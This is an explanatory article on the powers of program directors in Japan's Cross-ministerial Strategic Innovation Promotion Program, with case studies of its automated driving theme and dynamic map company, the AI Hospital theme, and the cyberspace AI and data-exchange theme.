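# Program directors in Japan's Cross-ministerial Strategic Innovation Promotion Program (SIP)

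## What SIP is and what a program director can decide

The Cross-ministerial Strategic Innovation Promotion Program (SIP) is a Japanese research program run by the Cabinet Office, the ministry that supports the prime minister. It funds research in fields that several ministries share, such as automated driving, disaster response and the search for deep-sea minerals, and aims to bring the results into everyday use. Its five-year phases began in fiscal 2014, 2018 and 2023. Each phase has 11 to 14 themes, each led by one program director. The director is a part-time official, usually with a career in a company or a university, who draws up the theme's research plan, divides its budget and chairs the committee on which the ministries are represented.

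### Money outside the ministries

Japanese ministries mostly fund research within their own fields. Self-driving cars fit this arrangement poorly because separate ministries or agencies oversee roads, traffic police, radio spectrum and the car industry. Officials call this problem *tatewari*, or vertical division.

In July 2013 the government's science council decided to create SIP as a program whose money the council itself would allocate. The council's *Policy on the Allocation of Science and Technology Budgets for Fiscal 2014* (2013) placed the funds in the Cabinet Office's budget. The council took its present name, the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation (CSTI), in May 2014. That month it argued in its *Basic Policy for Expenditure on Science, Technology and Innovation Promotion* (2014) that it needed stronger powers and a budget to act directly against the divisions between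 ministries and to turn basic research into products faster, because Japan's relative standing in science and innovation was falling.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in its case study *The Cross-ministerial Strategic Innovation Promotion Program (SIP)* (2020), reports that SIP was funded by a 4% cut to every ministry's science and innovation budget and received ¥32.5 billion a year from 2014 to 2017. Each theme received between ¥1.5 billion and ¥4 billion a year. The OECD sees the cut as an incentive for ministries to join SIP's themes and win back some of the money.

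### From the council to the laboratory

The prime minister chairs CSTI. In 2019 its other members were six cabinet ministers, the president of the Science Council of Japan and seven outside experts, according to the Cabinet Office's *SIP Overview* (2019). CSTI chooses the themes, designates the directors and sets the amount for each theme. For the first ten themes, it did all three in one table of its *Implementation Policy for SIP in Fiscal 2014* (2014). For example, it allotted ¥2 billion to Masanori Sugiyama, an engine specialist at Toyota, for work toward a combustion engine with 50% thermal efficiency, up from about 40% at the time. CSTI kept ¥1.5 billion in reserve, partly for needs that might come up during the year.

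The Governing Board, which consists of CSTI's expert members without the ministers, makes most of the working decisions. The OECD counted about 20 board meetings a year. The board reviews every theme's plan and evaluates its progress. Since 2018, a Cabinet Office adviser, now with a small team, has followed the themes on the board's behalf.

The director ranks below the board and works through the theme's Promoting Committee. The committee includes the ministries concerned, outside experts, the director's deputies and the management agency, and the Cabinet Office acts as its secretariat. The management agency, a public research body such as the New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization (NEDO), signs contracts with the companies, universities and institutes that do the research, and pays them.

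### The director's powers

The Governing Board first issued SIP's operational guidelines in May 2014. The English text, the Cabinet Office's *Operational Guidelines for Cross-ministerial Strategic Innovation Promotion Program (SIP)* (2014), reflects the June 2019 revision. The Cabinet Office's side-by-side comparison of the old and new *Operational Guidelines* (2022) shows that the board rewrote much of the document in December 2022, ahead of the third phase. A further revision in October 2024, shown in the Cabinet Office's second comparison of the *Operational Guidelines* (2024), did not change the director's powers. The English version can mislead because it calls a whole theme a "program" and the individual projects inside it "research themes."

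In 2019 the director's first job was to write a research and development plan. Since December 2022 the director must also write a strategy for social implementation, SIP's term for putting results to use as products, services, standards or rules. The strategy must cover technology, business models, regulation, public acceptance and the supply of skilled people. Either the director or the Cabinet Office may keep part of the document confidential.

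The director divides the theme's budget among its projects. The 2022 revision added the power to set each project's goals. The director can also change or end a project, or reorganize the team that carries it out. These powers apply only within the theme. The director can only make proposals, give advice and offer support on other ministries' related projects in BRIDGE, a companion program that helps ministries put research into practice.

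Program directors have less control over their sub-directors than they used to. Under the 2019 text, the director picked the sub-directors, the Cabinet Office appointed them, and they worked on the director's instructions. Now the director recommends candidates and the Governing Board chooses up to about five. The Cabinet Office explained in *On the Management Structure for the Next SIP* (2022) that sub-directors vote in the Promoting Committee, including on matters where the director has to abstain, and that votes by people the director had picked would invite suspicion. Directors still choose up to about two personal assistants, who have no vote. The Cabinet Office created that post because staff at some directors' own employers had been doing the work, which burdened the employers and raised doubts about who saw confidential information.

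When the Promoting Committee cannot agree, the director makes the final decision in consultation with the Cabinet Office. This rule appears in both the 2019 and 2024 guidelines. It is the director's strongest power over the ministries, since no single ministry can block a plan in committee by refusing to agree. However, it does not require a ministry to change a regulation or spend its own money. If a theme needs policy or regulatory changes, the Governing Board can hear from the director and the ministries and discuss a solution, but the ministry keeps its authority.

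### Approval, evaluation and contracts

A director's plan takes effect only after the Governing Board approves it. Before each fiscal year, the director takes a draft through the Promoting Committee, and the board comments on it and evaluates the theme. The board then sets the theme's basic content and budget. The director revises the draft to match, and the board votes on it.

A theme's funding depends partly on its evaluation. The Cabinet Office's *Operational Guidelines on SIP Evaluation* (2024) divide the funds into a base amount, which normally stays the same until a review in the third year, and an additional amount that the board sets each year according to progress. The researchers, the agency and the director first assess their own work. Outside specialists then review the projects, and an evaluation committee reports to the board. The board also scheduled a "stage gate" for fiscal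 2025 to review whether each project should continue from fiscal 2026. A project with no identified user, and no prospect of matching funds from companies or policy support from a ministry, would in principle end at that point. The director therefore shares the power to end projects with reviewers whom the agency convenes and the board approves.

The third limit is that the management agency signs the contracts and is legally responsible for them. It also advertises for researchers and runs the selection. The Cabinet Office picks the agency, and since December 2022 the director has not been allowed to hold a post there. However, a selection result becomes final only when both the director and the Cabinet Office accept it.

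In practice, this division of labor was not strictly followed. The Cabinet Office admitted in its 2022 paper that directors had in effect dictated the content of project specifications that agencies were supposed to write, and that agencies had helped write the directors' plans. Agencies could not manage projects on their own initiative, and the confusion slowed the work. Directors in the first two phases could therefore influence projects more than their written powers suggest, but they also depended more on agency staff.

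The remedy was to separate policy from execution. The agencies had already been renamed "research promotion agencies" in March 2022, because "management agency" suggested a body that only handled money. Each now appoints a project manager, who supervises researchers under the contract and may also serve as a sub-director. For every theme, the director and the agency sign an agreement that assigns each task to one of them. In the Cabinet Office's model agreement, the director alone divides the budget and the agency alone signs contracts.

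### Terms of employment and conflicts of interest

Directors are part-time Cabinet Office officials with renewable three-year terms. A phase lasts five years, so a director needs at least one renewal to serve a full phase. The Cabinet Office recruits directors by open call "in principle," which leaves room for exceptions, and the OECD reports that the prime minister appoints them. If a director falls ill or leaves, a sub-director the director named in advance takes over until a successor arrives.

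A part-time director can keep a job at a company or university, and that employer is often among the strongest candidates for the theme's funding. Under the 2019 guidelines, a director whose employer might receive funds had to stay out of the selection of researchers. If the employer was still selected, the director and the Cabinet Office had to confirm that the payment was unavoidable, explain it to the Governing Board and obtain approval before the award.

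The board dropped this procedure in December 2022 because, according to the Cabinet Office's *SIP Conflict-of-Interest Management Policy* (2022), the paperwork and delay had made it difficult in practice to fund a director's employer at all, and themes had suffered as a result. People with the right expertise tend to work for the organizations a theme most needs, so the policy treats a conflict of interest as normal, and as a problem only when someone puts their employer's interest ahead of SIP's.

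Under the new system, which the board laid down in the *SIP Conflict-of-Interest Management Rules* (2022), the director has different duties at different points:

- When the plan names the employer as a researcher, or changes the budget of a project the employer works on, the director does not vote on that part. Changes with only a minor effect are exempt.
- When the agency holds an open call that the employer might win, the director stays out of the selection and has no contact about the call with prospective applicants while it is open.
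- In any other decision that could send money to the employer, the director takes no part. This would seem to cover the director's final acceptance of a selection.

If doubts could still remain, for instance because the director's employer would receive most of the money, the director must declare the matter to the Cabinet Office before the decision. The Cabinet Office then consults a third-party committee, which can ask for documents and propose remedies. A director who disagrees can ask the committee once to reconsider. The same rules apply to sub-directors.

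These rules are lighter than the ones they replaced. The board no longer has to approve each payment to a director's employer, and the outside committee sees a case only if the director reports it. The rules cover the organization a director belongs to but have no clause on shareholdings or former employers. They also focus on votes and selections, although the policy acknowledges that outsiders may suspect a director of favoring an employer in how the plan is written. Directors can get advice from a lawyer whom the board appointed in March 2023 under the Cabinet Office's *On the Appointment of an Adviser on Conflict-of-Interest Management in SIP* (2023). *On the Establishment of a Third-Party Committee in SIP* (2023) also lists the lawyer, Kazuo Suzuki, as a committee member, so the person who advises a director may later help judge the same case.

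### Stopping one project to pay for another

Suppose a director in the third phase concludes that project A, a sensor being developed at a university, will not find a user, and wants to move project A's ¥200 million for the coming year to project B, a data platform in the same theme. The table shows what would happen to this request under the 2022 and 2024 rules.

| Step | Who acts | Whose agreement the director needs |
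|---|---|---|
| Make the case against A | The agency's project manager reports on progress; the director decides to propose the change | Nobody's |
| Check for conflicts | The director checks whether the employer works on A or B | Nobody's, but a director with a conflict does not vote and someone else takes the chair |
| Revise the plan | The Promoting Committee discusses ending A and enlarging B | The committee's; if it cannot agree, the director decides after consulting the Cabinet Office |
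| Approve the plan | The Governing Board reviews the revised plan and the theme's budget | The board's |
| Move the money | The agency winds up A's contract and changes B's | The agency's signature |

The agency has no vote on whether B deserves the money more than A, but no money moves until the agency has dealt with the contracts. This step takes longer if B is a new project, because the agency must write a specification along lines the director sets and normally has to hold an open call. The director and the Cabinet Office must then both accept the winner.

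The guidelines schedule revision of the plan for the months before a fiscal year begins and contain no separate procedure for a mid-year switch. They also don't name anyone to break a deadlock when the director has a conflict. Another member then runs the meeting, but the director has the power of final decision. If project B were in a different theme, the director could not move the money, because only the Governing Board and CSTI divide funds between themes.

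## Automated driving under Hiroyuki Watanabe and Seigo Kuzumaki, 2013–2023

Two Toyota executives led SIP's automated driving theme from start to finish. CSTI chose Hiroyuki Watanabe at the end of 2013, and his sub-director, Seigo Kuzumaki, took over when Watanabe fell ill in 2015. Kuzumaki wrote the fullest account of their work, *Looking Back upon SIP-adus History*, a chapter of the theme's 2023 final report. (SIP-adus, the theme's nickname, stands for Automated Driving for Universal Services.) He wrote it so that later projects could borrow the theme's management methods. He is candid about friction and waste, but he was describing his own project.

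### Watanabe's aim

Watanabe had spent his career at Toyota. According to the profile the Cabinet Office printed with a 2014 interview, he started there in 1967, became chief engineer of the Crown sedan in 1986 and joined the board in 1996, where he worked on the Prius hybrid and fuel cells. His later duties included intelligent transport systems (ITS), which exchange data between vehicles, roads and traffic managers. He also chaired ITS Japan, an organization that promotes them.

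In the interview, Watanabe treated automated driving as a means of eliminating traffic deaths. Japan had 4,373 in 2013 and a national target of 2,500 or fewer by 2018, but the decline had flattened. He proposed working backward from the goal, as the Apollo program had, by setting a high target, listing existing technologies and then developing the missing ones. Kuzumaki (2015), in *SIP Automated Driving System*, put the aims in the same order: fewer deaths, a stronger car industry and a new urban transport system for the 2020 Tokyo Olympics.

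Kuzumaki later argued that this early agreement kept the theme consistent. Because the purpose was safety, the theme could include better driver assistance as well as self-driving. However, the deadline for reducing traffic deaths slipped. *Automated Driving System*, a Cabinet Office brochure from about 2017, gives 2020 as the deadline for getting below 2,500 deaths a year and lists 3,904 deaths for 2016.

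### Meetings on and off the record

SIP formally began in June 2014, but a preparatory committee for automated driving started work early that year. It had a steering committee and three working groups, which together met up to seven times a month. Members came from the police, the communications and industry ministries, the transport ministry's road and vehicle departments, the car industry, universities and the press.

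No one from a private company had led the ministries in this way before, and Kuzumaki recalls that they were wary. The Japanese edition of his chapter, hosted by the Cabinet Office, uses the stock phrase *gishin anki*, which means being so suspicious that one sees threats everywhere. He credits Watanabe with still getting officials of counselor rank, roughly division heads, to attend every meeting.

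Each official group had a private-sector counterpart that met weekly, and almost every carmaker took part. Anyone could attend, people spoke as individuals and not for their companies, and nobody took minutes. Kuzumaki believes that these discussions did much to build a consensus in the industry. Without minutes, outsiders cannot check how that consensus formed or which companies shaped it.

Watanabe already had some evidence that rivals would share data. At a reception in June 2014, he said ITS Japan had merged different companies' vehicle-tracking data after the 2011 earthquake to show relief crews which roads cars were getting through (ITS Japan, *Questions and Answers with Chairman Watanabe*, 2014). He added that government data covered only about 400,000 of Japan's 1.2 million kilometers of road.

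The weekly meetings produced several of the theme's main ideas, including a shared map for self-driving cars. The preparatory committee accepted them into the research plan, but in the first year industry's proposals received less than ¥100 million of a budget of about ¥2.5 billion.

### What rivals would share

The theme separated a "cooperative area," in which competing companies worked together, from a "competitive area" that each kept to itself. Carmakers were already competing on in-vehicle sensors and control systems, so Kuzumaki wrote in 2015 that the theme should concentrate on what they could not easily build alone. That meant precise maps, information from roads and other vehicles, protection against hacking, and a national accident database. The theme also covered guidelines for the human-machine interface (HMI), through which car and driver communicate, because designs that differed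 between companies might confuse drivers and cause accidents.

The technical case for sharing was that a car's own sensors cannot detect what is around a corner. About half of Japan's traffic deaths occurred at or near intersections. Kuzumaki compared relying on the car's sensors alone to driving in complete darkness with only the headlights on.

The outside experts who helped the Governing Board evaluate SIP's first phase agreed that automated driving had needed an organizer. According to the Cabinet Office's 2019 report of that evaluation, the field had no leader before SIP, rivalry kept companies apart, and no company could easily get several ministries to build digital infrastructure or change rules. The evaluators considered the distinction between cooperative and competitive areas one of SIP's major achievements. They relied partly on interviews and questionnaires with about 80 people,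 but many of them, including all the directors, had worked in the program.

Kuzumaki writes that the boundary between cooperative and competitive subjects often differed from company to company, so telling everyone that a subject was cooperative persuaded nobody. The organizers had to find out what each company would never give up, then show the company what it would gain by sharing the rest.

### Moving money to industry's projects

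In the first years, the director had less power over the budget in practice than on paper. The ministries could not agree on a management agency, so the Cabinet Office allocated the money to them each year and ran the open calls for industry's projects itself. Kuzumaki calls this very inefficient. NEDO became the management agency only in 2017. It signed multi-year contracts and set each year's amount according to progress, which left more time for development.

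As acting director, Kuzumaki wanted to expand industry's projects before the third year began. In autumn 2015 he presented the theme to CSTI, where Prime Minister Shinzo Abe announced that large road tests would take place in 2017. Support from the ministries became easier to obtain. Kuzumaki then merged or ended projects to leave five priorities from fiscal 2016:

- dynamic maps
- HMI
- information security
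- pedestrian accidents
- next-generation urban transport

Contractors resisted because the change upset the original plan, but the ministries accepted it. Kuzumaki does not say how much money moved. His account suggests that a director could redirect a theme halfway through, though this one was backed by a public commitment from the prime minister and still had to win over the ministries.

Watanabe died in March 2016, shortly before the new priorities took effect, and Kuzumaki formally became director the next month. He had trained in aeronautical engineering, joined Toyota's body design department in 1985 and specialized in vehicle safety from 2003.

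### The high-definition map

A self-driving car needs to know exactly where it is and how much road it can use. An ordinary navigation map cannot tell it where the curb is, or whether there is room to steer around a parked truck. The theme's answer was the "dynamic map," a three-dimensional map of the road with layers of changing information attached to it. The Cabinet Office's brochure describes four layers:

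| Layer | Examples | Time between updates |
|---|---|---|
| Static | Road surface, lanes, three-dimensional structures | A day to a month |
| Quasi-static | Traffic regulations, roadworks, area weather | Up to an hour |
| Quasi-dynamic | Accidents, congestion, local weather | Up to a minute |
| Dynamic | Signals, nearby vehicles, pedestrians | Up to a second |

The static layer was the first to become a product, and it created a conflict between carmakers and mapmakers. A separate map for every carmaker would have been expensive for both industries, but a common map threatened the mapmakers' business of selling map data. The participants therefore asked which physical features of the road an automated car needs at a minimum. They agreed to survey and draw those features together, and anything a company added remained its own.

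The companies then invested in the joint map company, which dates from June 13, 2016, according to the Tokyo Stock Exchange. It began as a planning company and became an operating business, Dynamic Map Platform, in June 2017. The Cabinet Office counted 17 shareholders in 2019, including nine carmakers and six mapping and related firms; the investor research note *Dynamic Map Platform(336A TSE Growth)* gives the number of carmakers as ten.

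Road tests began around Tokyo in October 2017 and were open to foreign companies. More than 20 organizations had joined when Sugimoto and Kuzumaki described the tests in *SIP-adus* (2018). The test routes included the Tomei Expressway, which runs west from Tokyo. The company used the results to improve the map, and in 2018 it began selling data for all of Japan's roads reserved for motor vehicles, about 30,000 kilometers.

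### Honda's Level 3 car

In March 2021 Honda began selling the world's first Level 3 car, a version of its Legend sedan, in Japan. Watanabe had explained Level 3 in 2014 as the stage at which the car does all the accelerating, steering and braking and the driver responds only in an emergency. Level 3 driving is possible only under set conditions, such as on certain roads. Watanabe had expected it to arrive in the first half of the 2020s. The Legend used the shared map, as did Nissan and Toyota models with advanced driver assistance.

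The directors got competitors to agree on a common map, put public money into it and organized the tests. The carmakers and mapping firms supplied the company's capital, and Honda developed the car. The legal change began elsewhere in government, at the Cabinet Secretariat, which coordinates policy for the cabinet. In April 2018 it published an outline of the rules that automated driving would require, and amendments to the Road Traffic Act and the Road Transport Vehicle Act followed. Without those amendments, Honda could not have sold the car for use at Level 3. Kuzumaki calls the launch a joint product of SIP's research and the Cabinet Secretariat's roadmap.

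Tateo Arimoto, a science policy specialist at the National Graduate Institute for Policy Studies, divided the work in a similar way in a chapter of the same final report. Arimoto sorted it into three levels, using a framework from an OECD study of research programs built around social goals. The Cabinet Secretariat's roadmap set the direction. SIP, under its director, coordinated the ministries and companies, partly through behind-the-scenes discussions. Companies, universities and local governments then carried out the projects. On this reading, the director's job was extremely important but belonged to the middle level of a larger policy.

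Arimoto was an insider, however, listed in the 2017 brochure as one of Kuzumaki's sub-directors. The two differ on why the theme's Japanese name changed in 2018 from "automated driving systems" to "automated driving", which is a small reason for caution about Arimoto's account. Arimoto presents the change as a strong statement of a social vision. Kuzumaki explains it more modestly, saying that the Governing Board had insisted on new work instead of leftovers from the first phase and that the new term had become the common one.

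### The map company in 2025 and 2026

Dynamic Map Platform listed on the Tokyo Stock Exchange's Growth Market in March 2025. By then most of its map was outside Japan, because in 2019 it had bought Ushr, an American mapping company in which General Motors had invested. Dynamic Map Platform's *Results Presentation for the First Quarter of the Year Ending March 2027* (2026) gives the map's total length as 1.8 million kilometers, including about 1.56 million in North America and 33,000 kilometers of expressway in Japan. Six carmakers were using the data in 39 models.

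Dynamic Map Platform's *Financial Results for the Year Ended March 2026* (2026) show that sales fell 24% to ¥5.69 billion and the operating loss grew to ¥1.88 billion, from ¥1.22 billion a year earlier. Sales of licenses to use existing data more than doubled, to ¥2.59 billion, but income from mapping and other projects halved. In the quarter to June 2026 the company lost another ¥999 million on sales of ¥1.15 billion, of which only ¥142 million came from Japan.

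Dynamic Map Platform forecast full-year sales of ¥7 billion. It had set the same target for the previous year, then lowered it to ¥5.5 billion, citing delayed projects (*Dynamic Map Platform Announces Third-Quarter Results*, 2026).

Much of the growth in licenses comes from companies that develop AI-based driving software and use the data to train and test it. The map company now builds photorealistic 3D scenes from its surveys for this training and testing. In 2026, a foreign chipmaker that had licensed the North American data also ordered data for Europe, South Korea and Japan.

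Eight years after commercial sales began, the company had yet to cover its costs. Its losses show that a theme can bring its result to market without making it a secure business. They do not make the original bargain a bad one for the carmakers, who wanted to avoid each paying for a separate map.

Some of the theme's participants still follow its technical premise. Chiang (2026), in *Japan's automakers turn to vehicle-road coordination to advance autonomous driving*, reported in October that Nissan, Subaru and Toyota were exhibiting systems that combine a car's own equipment with cloud data and roadside infrastructure. Chiang describes this as a strategic choice over relying solely on AI in the vehicle. The trade-show exhibits do not show which approach will work better.

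### The second phase

Automated driving was one of the 12 themes of SIP's second phase, and Kuzumaki again led it. The two phases overlapped in fiscal 2018. SIP-adus puts the first phase's budget for that year at ¥2.8 billion, and the Cabinet Office puts the second's at ¥3 billion. The new plan extended the work from expressways to ordinary roads, and to freight and passenger services.

Rearranging the projects midway through the first phase had taken a great deal of effort, so Kuzumaki divided the second phase into periods of three and two years and scheduled a review at the end of the third year. Projects that looked likely to reach the market by then received priority in the budget.

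He also changed who took part. The Governing Board had complained that industry dominated the first phase and academics were too little involved. In response, the theme recruited university and institute researchers as working group members, contractors, test participants and reviewers. It also asked industry bodies to send official representatives instead of relying on volunteers, as the first phase had. Experts from the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association became especially active. Kuzumaki believes that full collaboration between industry, universities and government began with these changes, though he does not measure what the academics contributed.

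Choosing the main subject was hard. Once the static map was on sale, adding live traffic information was the natural next step. The organizers also planned a large joint test ride at the Tokyo Olympics to attract as many companies as possible. The ride never took place, but Kuzumaki argues that the deadline sped up work on the technology and the rules.

A second project came from asking carmakers what was delaying them. Each was repeating long road tests to show that its cars were safe. The theme therefore developed a simulator that can test several kinds of sensor at once. The work made little progress until the participants agreed on what the finished product should look like. A subsidiary of the IT company BIPROGY later began selling the simulator.

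### Kuzumaki's advice to later directors

Kuzumaki found people harder to manage than money or schedules. A joint project needs good engineers, whom their companies also need. Senior managers have to understand why they should lend them, and an engineer's immediate boss has to see progress, or the company may call the engineer back halfway through. Kuzumaki therefore gave participants material to explain the project inside their own companies. Ministry officials changed posts often and had little time to brief their successors, but he found that regular meetings kept the work going.

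He also advises on getting rival companies to agree. Because they tend to support a joint project in general but object to every detail, he recommends spending little time on concepts and showing engineers something concrete early, even if it is small. The engineers will criticize it on technical grounds, and the team can improve it. He also warns against letting a project's targets replace its purpose. If the results no longer serve the purpose, the director should change course or stop. Delay worried him most, and he compared a planner's hesitation to a driver braking slightly on a gentle slope and bringing the traffic far behind to a halt.

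Kuzumaki adds that other directors work in different ways and circumstances, so not all of this will apply to them. He had advantages many would lack, including a concentrated industry, a respected predecessor from its largest company and a product that several competitors needed at the same time.

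## The 2018 recruitment and the directors of AI Hospital and cyberspace technology

The government set aside ¥32.5 billion for SIP's second phase in a supplementary budget for fiscal 2017 and chose the themes before it had anyone to lead them. It was still looking for directors when SIP-adus (2018) set out the plans.

### A two-week call

The Governing Board chose 12 themes on March 8, 2018. The Cabinet Office opened its call for directors the next day and closed it on March 23. After an application review and interviews with board members, the board approved the selected directors on April 12.

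Fifteen people applied for the 12 posts. The board chose 11: five from companies, including Kuzumaki, and six from academia. It found nobody suitable for the theme on photonics and quantum technology, so the Cabinet Office advertised that post again.

There was little competition for the posts. If each person applied for only one theme, the board turned down four people, and at least seven of the 11 successful candidates had no rival. The Cabinet Office's notice contains no figures for individual themes or information on whether officials had approached anyone before the call. A two-week deadline favors people who already know that a post is coming, but that alone does not show that officials had picked the winners in advance.

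The terms may also have kept down the number of applicants. In early 2019 the Cabinet Office advertised for a successor to Teruo Kishi, who led the materials theme. Applicants needed Japanese citizenship and either ten years of experience managing joint projects between industry, government and universities or one project of comparable weight. The job took two days a week and paid ¥26,200 a day, or about ¥2.7 million over a full year. If the new director came from a company, that company was in principle barred from winning new contracts from the theme. For a professor, the restriction covered only the professor's own laboratory, so it affected universities less than companies.

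The third phase allowed far more time. According to the Cabinet Office's *Background to the Third Phase of SIP and Procedure for Selecting Program Directors* (2023), the board picked 15 candidate directors in May 2022, and they spent June to December studying whether their proposed themes were feasible. The Cabinet Office held another open call for the permanent posts in February 2023.

### Yusuke Nakamura and AI Hospital

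Yusuke Nakamura, a genome scientist, was a professor of medicine and surgery at the University of Chicago when the board chose him to lead AI Hospital. He had published more than 1,540 papers, by the Cabinet Office's count.

Nakamura thought Japanese medicine had been slow to adopt new technology because three groups were not working together. He described them in his closing presentation to the Governing Board, *Advanced Diagnosis and Treatment System by AI Hospital* (2023). Companies had good technology that did not fit what hospitals needed. Hospitals did not fully see why they needed AI and had no way to introduce it. The Japan Medical Association, with more than 170,000 members, saw the need but was still looking for a way to act on it.

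The theme set out to pool medical data, analyze it with AI and reduce the paperwork that keeps doctors and nurses away from patients. It had five parts:

- secure databases and a dictionary of medical language
- software that writes up consultations and explains procedures, and a platform for distributing medical AI
- cancer tests that use blood samples, and AI to guide colonoscopes
- trials in hospitals
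- patents, technical standards and links with companies

Keio University Hospital, Osaka University Hospital, the National Center for Child Health and Development, the Cancer Institute Hospital and Yokosuka Kyosai Hospital ran trials. Participating companies included Hitachi, NTT Communications, Olympus and BIPROGY.

The theme used two techniques to compare hospitals without exposing patients' records. Secret sharing splits a file into fragments and stores them in different places, so someone who steals one fragment learns nothing from it. Secure computation runs calculations on encrypted data and reveals only the result. The children's center used insurance claims to compare treatment at 16 pediatric hospitals and found large differences in how often children hospitalized with asthma had to return within a week.

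The dictionary grew to about 440,000 terms, including everyday expressions that patients use. Speech recognition software uses it to turn a nurse's dictation into a written record. A program can also use the links between terms to list diseases that match a patient's symptoms.

### What the hospital trials found

The theme began with ambitious targets. Within three years, doctors were to spend twice as much time making eye contact with patients. Within five years, they were to do almost no typing, explanations were to take half as long, and half of all medical staff were to notice a lighter workload.

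Many of the results the Cabinet Office highlights in the theme's final report come from a single hospital. Keio used an animated avatar to explain CT scans that require an injected dye, and the report estimates that this saves doctors about 3,000 hours a year. It also estimates that national use would save "several thousand hours," which is hard to reconcile with 3,000 hours at one hospital. Another estimate is that automatic speech transcription could save nurses 77 million hours if every hospital in Japan used it to record temperature, pulse and other vital signs.

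Other results are more modest but easier to interpret:

- At Yokosuka Kyosai Hospital, a television announcer coached nurses to speak clearly, which raised the accuracy of speech recognition by about 10% on average. Accuracy reached the low 90s, still short of the 95% target.
- A robot cut medical staff's exposure to radiation during PET scans by about half, according to the Cabinet Office's *SIP Pamphlet 2020* (2020).
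- Early work suggested that a blood test could replace a tissue sample in about 70% of patients with lung and some other cancers. Clinical trials were still under way in March 2023.
- Olympus fell behind on its self-guiding colonoscope because the pandemic made it difficult to test on patients.

In fiscal 2020 the theme also responded to the pandemic by building a database of 1,778 hospital patients with COVID-19 for researchers developing drugs and vaccines. Only 163 of the entries included detailed analysis of blood or airway samples. The other 1,615 combined medical records with chest CT images.

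One trial ran into the divisions between ministries that SIP was supposed to overcome. About 350 people a year arrive at Yokosuka Kyosai Hospital by ambulance in cardiac arrest, but the hospital could not see data from the ambulance in real time. The communications ministry was responsible for information in the ambulance and the health ministry for information in the hospital. The final report blames these divisions (*tatewari*) for the impasse and credits the city of Yokosuka with ending it there. The director chaired a committee of ministries but still needed a local government's help, and the report expresses only a hope that the rest of the country will follow.

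Payment was another limit, because hospitals have more reason to buy digital tools if the national fee schedule rewards their use. The final report calls this issue important but beyond the project's scope.

### A platform for medical AI

Nakamura's main answer to the split between companies, hospitals and doctors was a shared platform. A doctor chooses a service, such as help in reading a scan, from an online menu. The platform sends the data to the AI supplier, with the patient's identity protected, and returns the result. Small hospitals and clinics can use AI this way without making separate arrangements with each supplier.

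Two organizations ran the platform. Hitachi, BIPROGY, IBM Japan, SoftBank and the trading company Mitsui & Co. founded a research association in April 2021 to build the technology. The Japan Medical Association set up an AI Hospital Promotion Center to represent the users. The center's job was to register doctors and hospitals, and the Japan Medical Association also planned for it to help govern the platform (Japan Medical Association, 2021).

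The platform began a small trial in August 2021 with a program that helps doctors find brain aneurysms. It later added several tools, including one from the children's center that identifies bacteria from a smartphone photograph of a microscope image. By March 2023 the association had more than ten members. To keep the results in use, it planned to turn part of itself into a company that year, and the Japan Medical Association was to take over the dictionary, which needs constant updating. It was not yet clear that the platform could cover its costs.

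The final report lists more than 60 talks that Nakamura gave to promote the work between January 2019 and November 2022. His audiences included hospital directors, surgeons, patent officials and Mitsui group executives. He mainly argued that AI would make medicine more humane by giving doctors time for their patients. He called one 2022 talk to orthopedic surgeons "Bringing back 'Empathy' in medicine through AI and digitalization."

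He also saw medical AI as a matter of national interest. In his closing presentation, he wrote that combining AI with a database of medical and DNA information would affect the nation's fate, and that China and South Korea had already begun to use genomic information in prevention and treatment. The final report questions whether Japan should rely on foreign AI for sensitive health data. In practice, the theme still involved foreign companies. IBM's Japanese subsidiary helped found the platform association, BIPROGY tested systems from Microsoft, IBM and Google, and the Cancer Institute Hospital evaluated Google's AI for breast cancer screening.

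### Yuichiro Anzai and cyberspace technology

The cyberspace theme dealt with AI and big data. Its director was Yuichiro Anzai, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at Keio University. The Cabinet Office's 2018 list, a 2019 Japan Medical Association list and the 2023 evaluation all name him as director. The computer scientist Hiroto Yasuura does not appear as a later director in these sources, or among the four sub-directors in the theme's final report.

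Anzai explained his strategy in a foreword to that report, NEDO's *Cyberspace Technology Using Big Data and AI*. He thought Japan could not overtake the United States and China by developing AI in the same direction. He saw its chance in attention to detail and to the people who use a product, which he believed had made Japanese cars and transistor radios successful after the war. He therefore directed the theme toward AI that helps people deal with each other in nursing care, education and customer service. He argued by historical analogy and did not show that the same strengths carry over to AI.

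The theme aimed to produce at least 20 practical applications that raised productivity by 10% or more. It had three main lines of research, and a fourth project in fiscal 2019 designed common structures for smart-city and personal data systems.

### Helping people deal with people

In an interview in NEDO's report, Masaaki Mochimaru, the sub-director in charge of human interaction, said that buyers do not care whether a person or a machine assembled their car, but that in services, full automation tends to lower the price a business can charge. A sushi restaurant can use machines in the kitchen, but customers value a person who serves them at the counter. The theme therefore tried to help less experienced staff provide better service instead of replacing them.

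This is technically difficult because customers often do not say what they need. Another sub-director, Atsunori Kanemura, gave the example of two passengers who miss a flight. One is returning from a holiday and can wait until the next day, while the other has a meeting and would accept a flight to a nearby airport the same day. An experienced agent can often tell them apart by their expressions and manner. The researchers wanted AI to make similar inferences from speech, faces and gestures, then suggest what the agent should do.

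Some of the work reached customers. The start-up aba developed a sensor that detects urine and feces by smell and tells them apart. Its software predicts when each care home resident will need help, so staff can plan around the resident instead of a fixed timetable. The medical software company Allm added AI tools to Team, its information-sharing system for care workers. Anzai (2023) reported in closing slides that 2,850 facilities were paying to use Team by August 2022. That figure covers the whole product, so it does not show how much the AI contributed.

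Personal data were an obstacle here too. Mochimaru had hoped to publish the projects' data, but care and education records proved hard to release even without names. The researchers published trained AI models where they could not publish the data. In 2023 Mochimaru became a director himself, for the third phase's theme on the virtual economy, according to the Cabinet Office's *Themes and Program Directors of the Third Phase of SIP*.

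### Data exchange and negotiation between AIs

The second line of research developed CADDE (Connector Architecture for Decentralized Data Exchange), a system for finding and sharing data across fields. Each organization keeps its own data instead of sending them to a central database, and publishes a catalog that describes them. A user searches the catalogs, and software called a connector then requests the data from the organization that holds them. CADDE also checks users' identities, handles the terms of use, and records where the data came from and how they have changed.

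For example, a city planning for floods could find rainfall, road and population data in one search, even though three organizations hold them. This approach avoids having to persuade ministries and companies to give all their data to one body, but it works only if enough of them connect and describe their data in compatible terms.

The theme began offering the connector to other SIP themes and outside organizations in fiscal 2020. By March 2023 the technology was close to regular operation, and Anzai was presenting a plan to build CADDE into DATA-EX, a national data-sharing initiative, and to link it with city data platforms in Tokyo and Osaka and with European systems such as Gaia-X.

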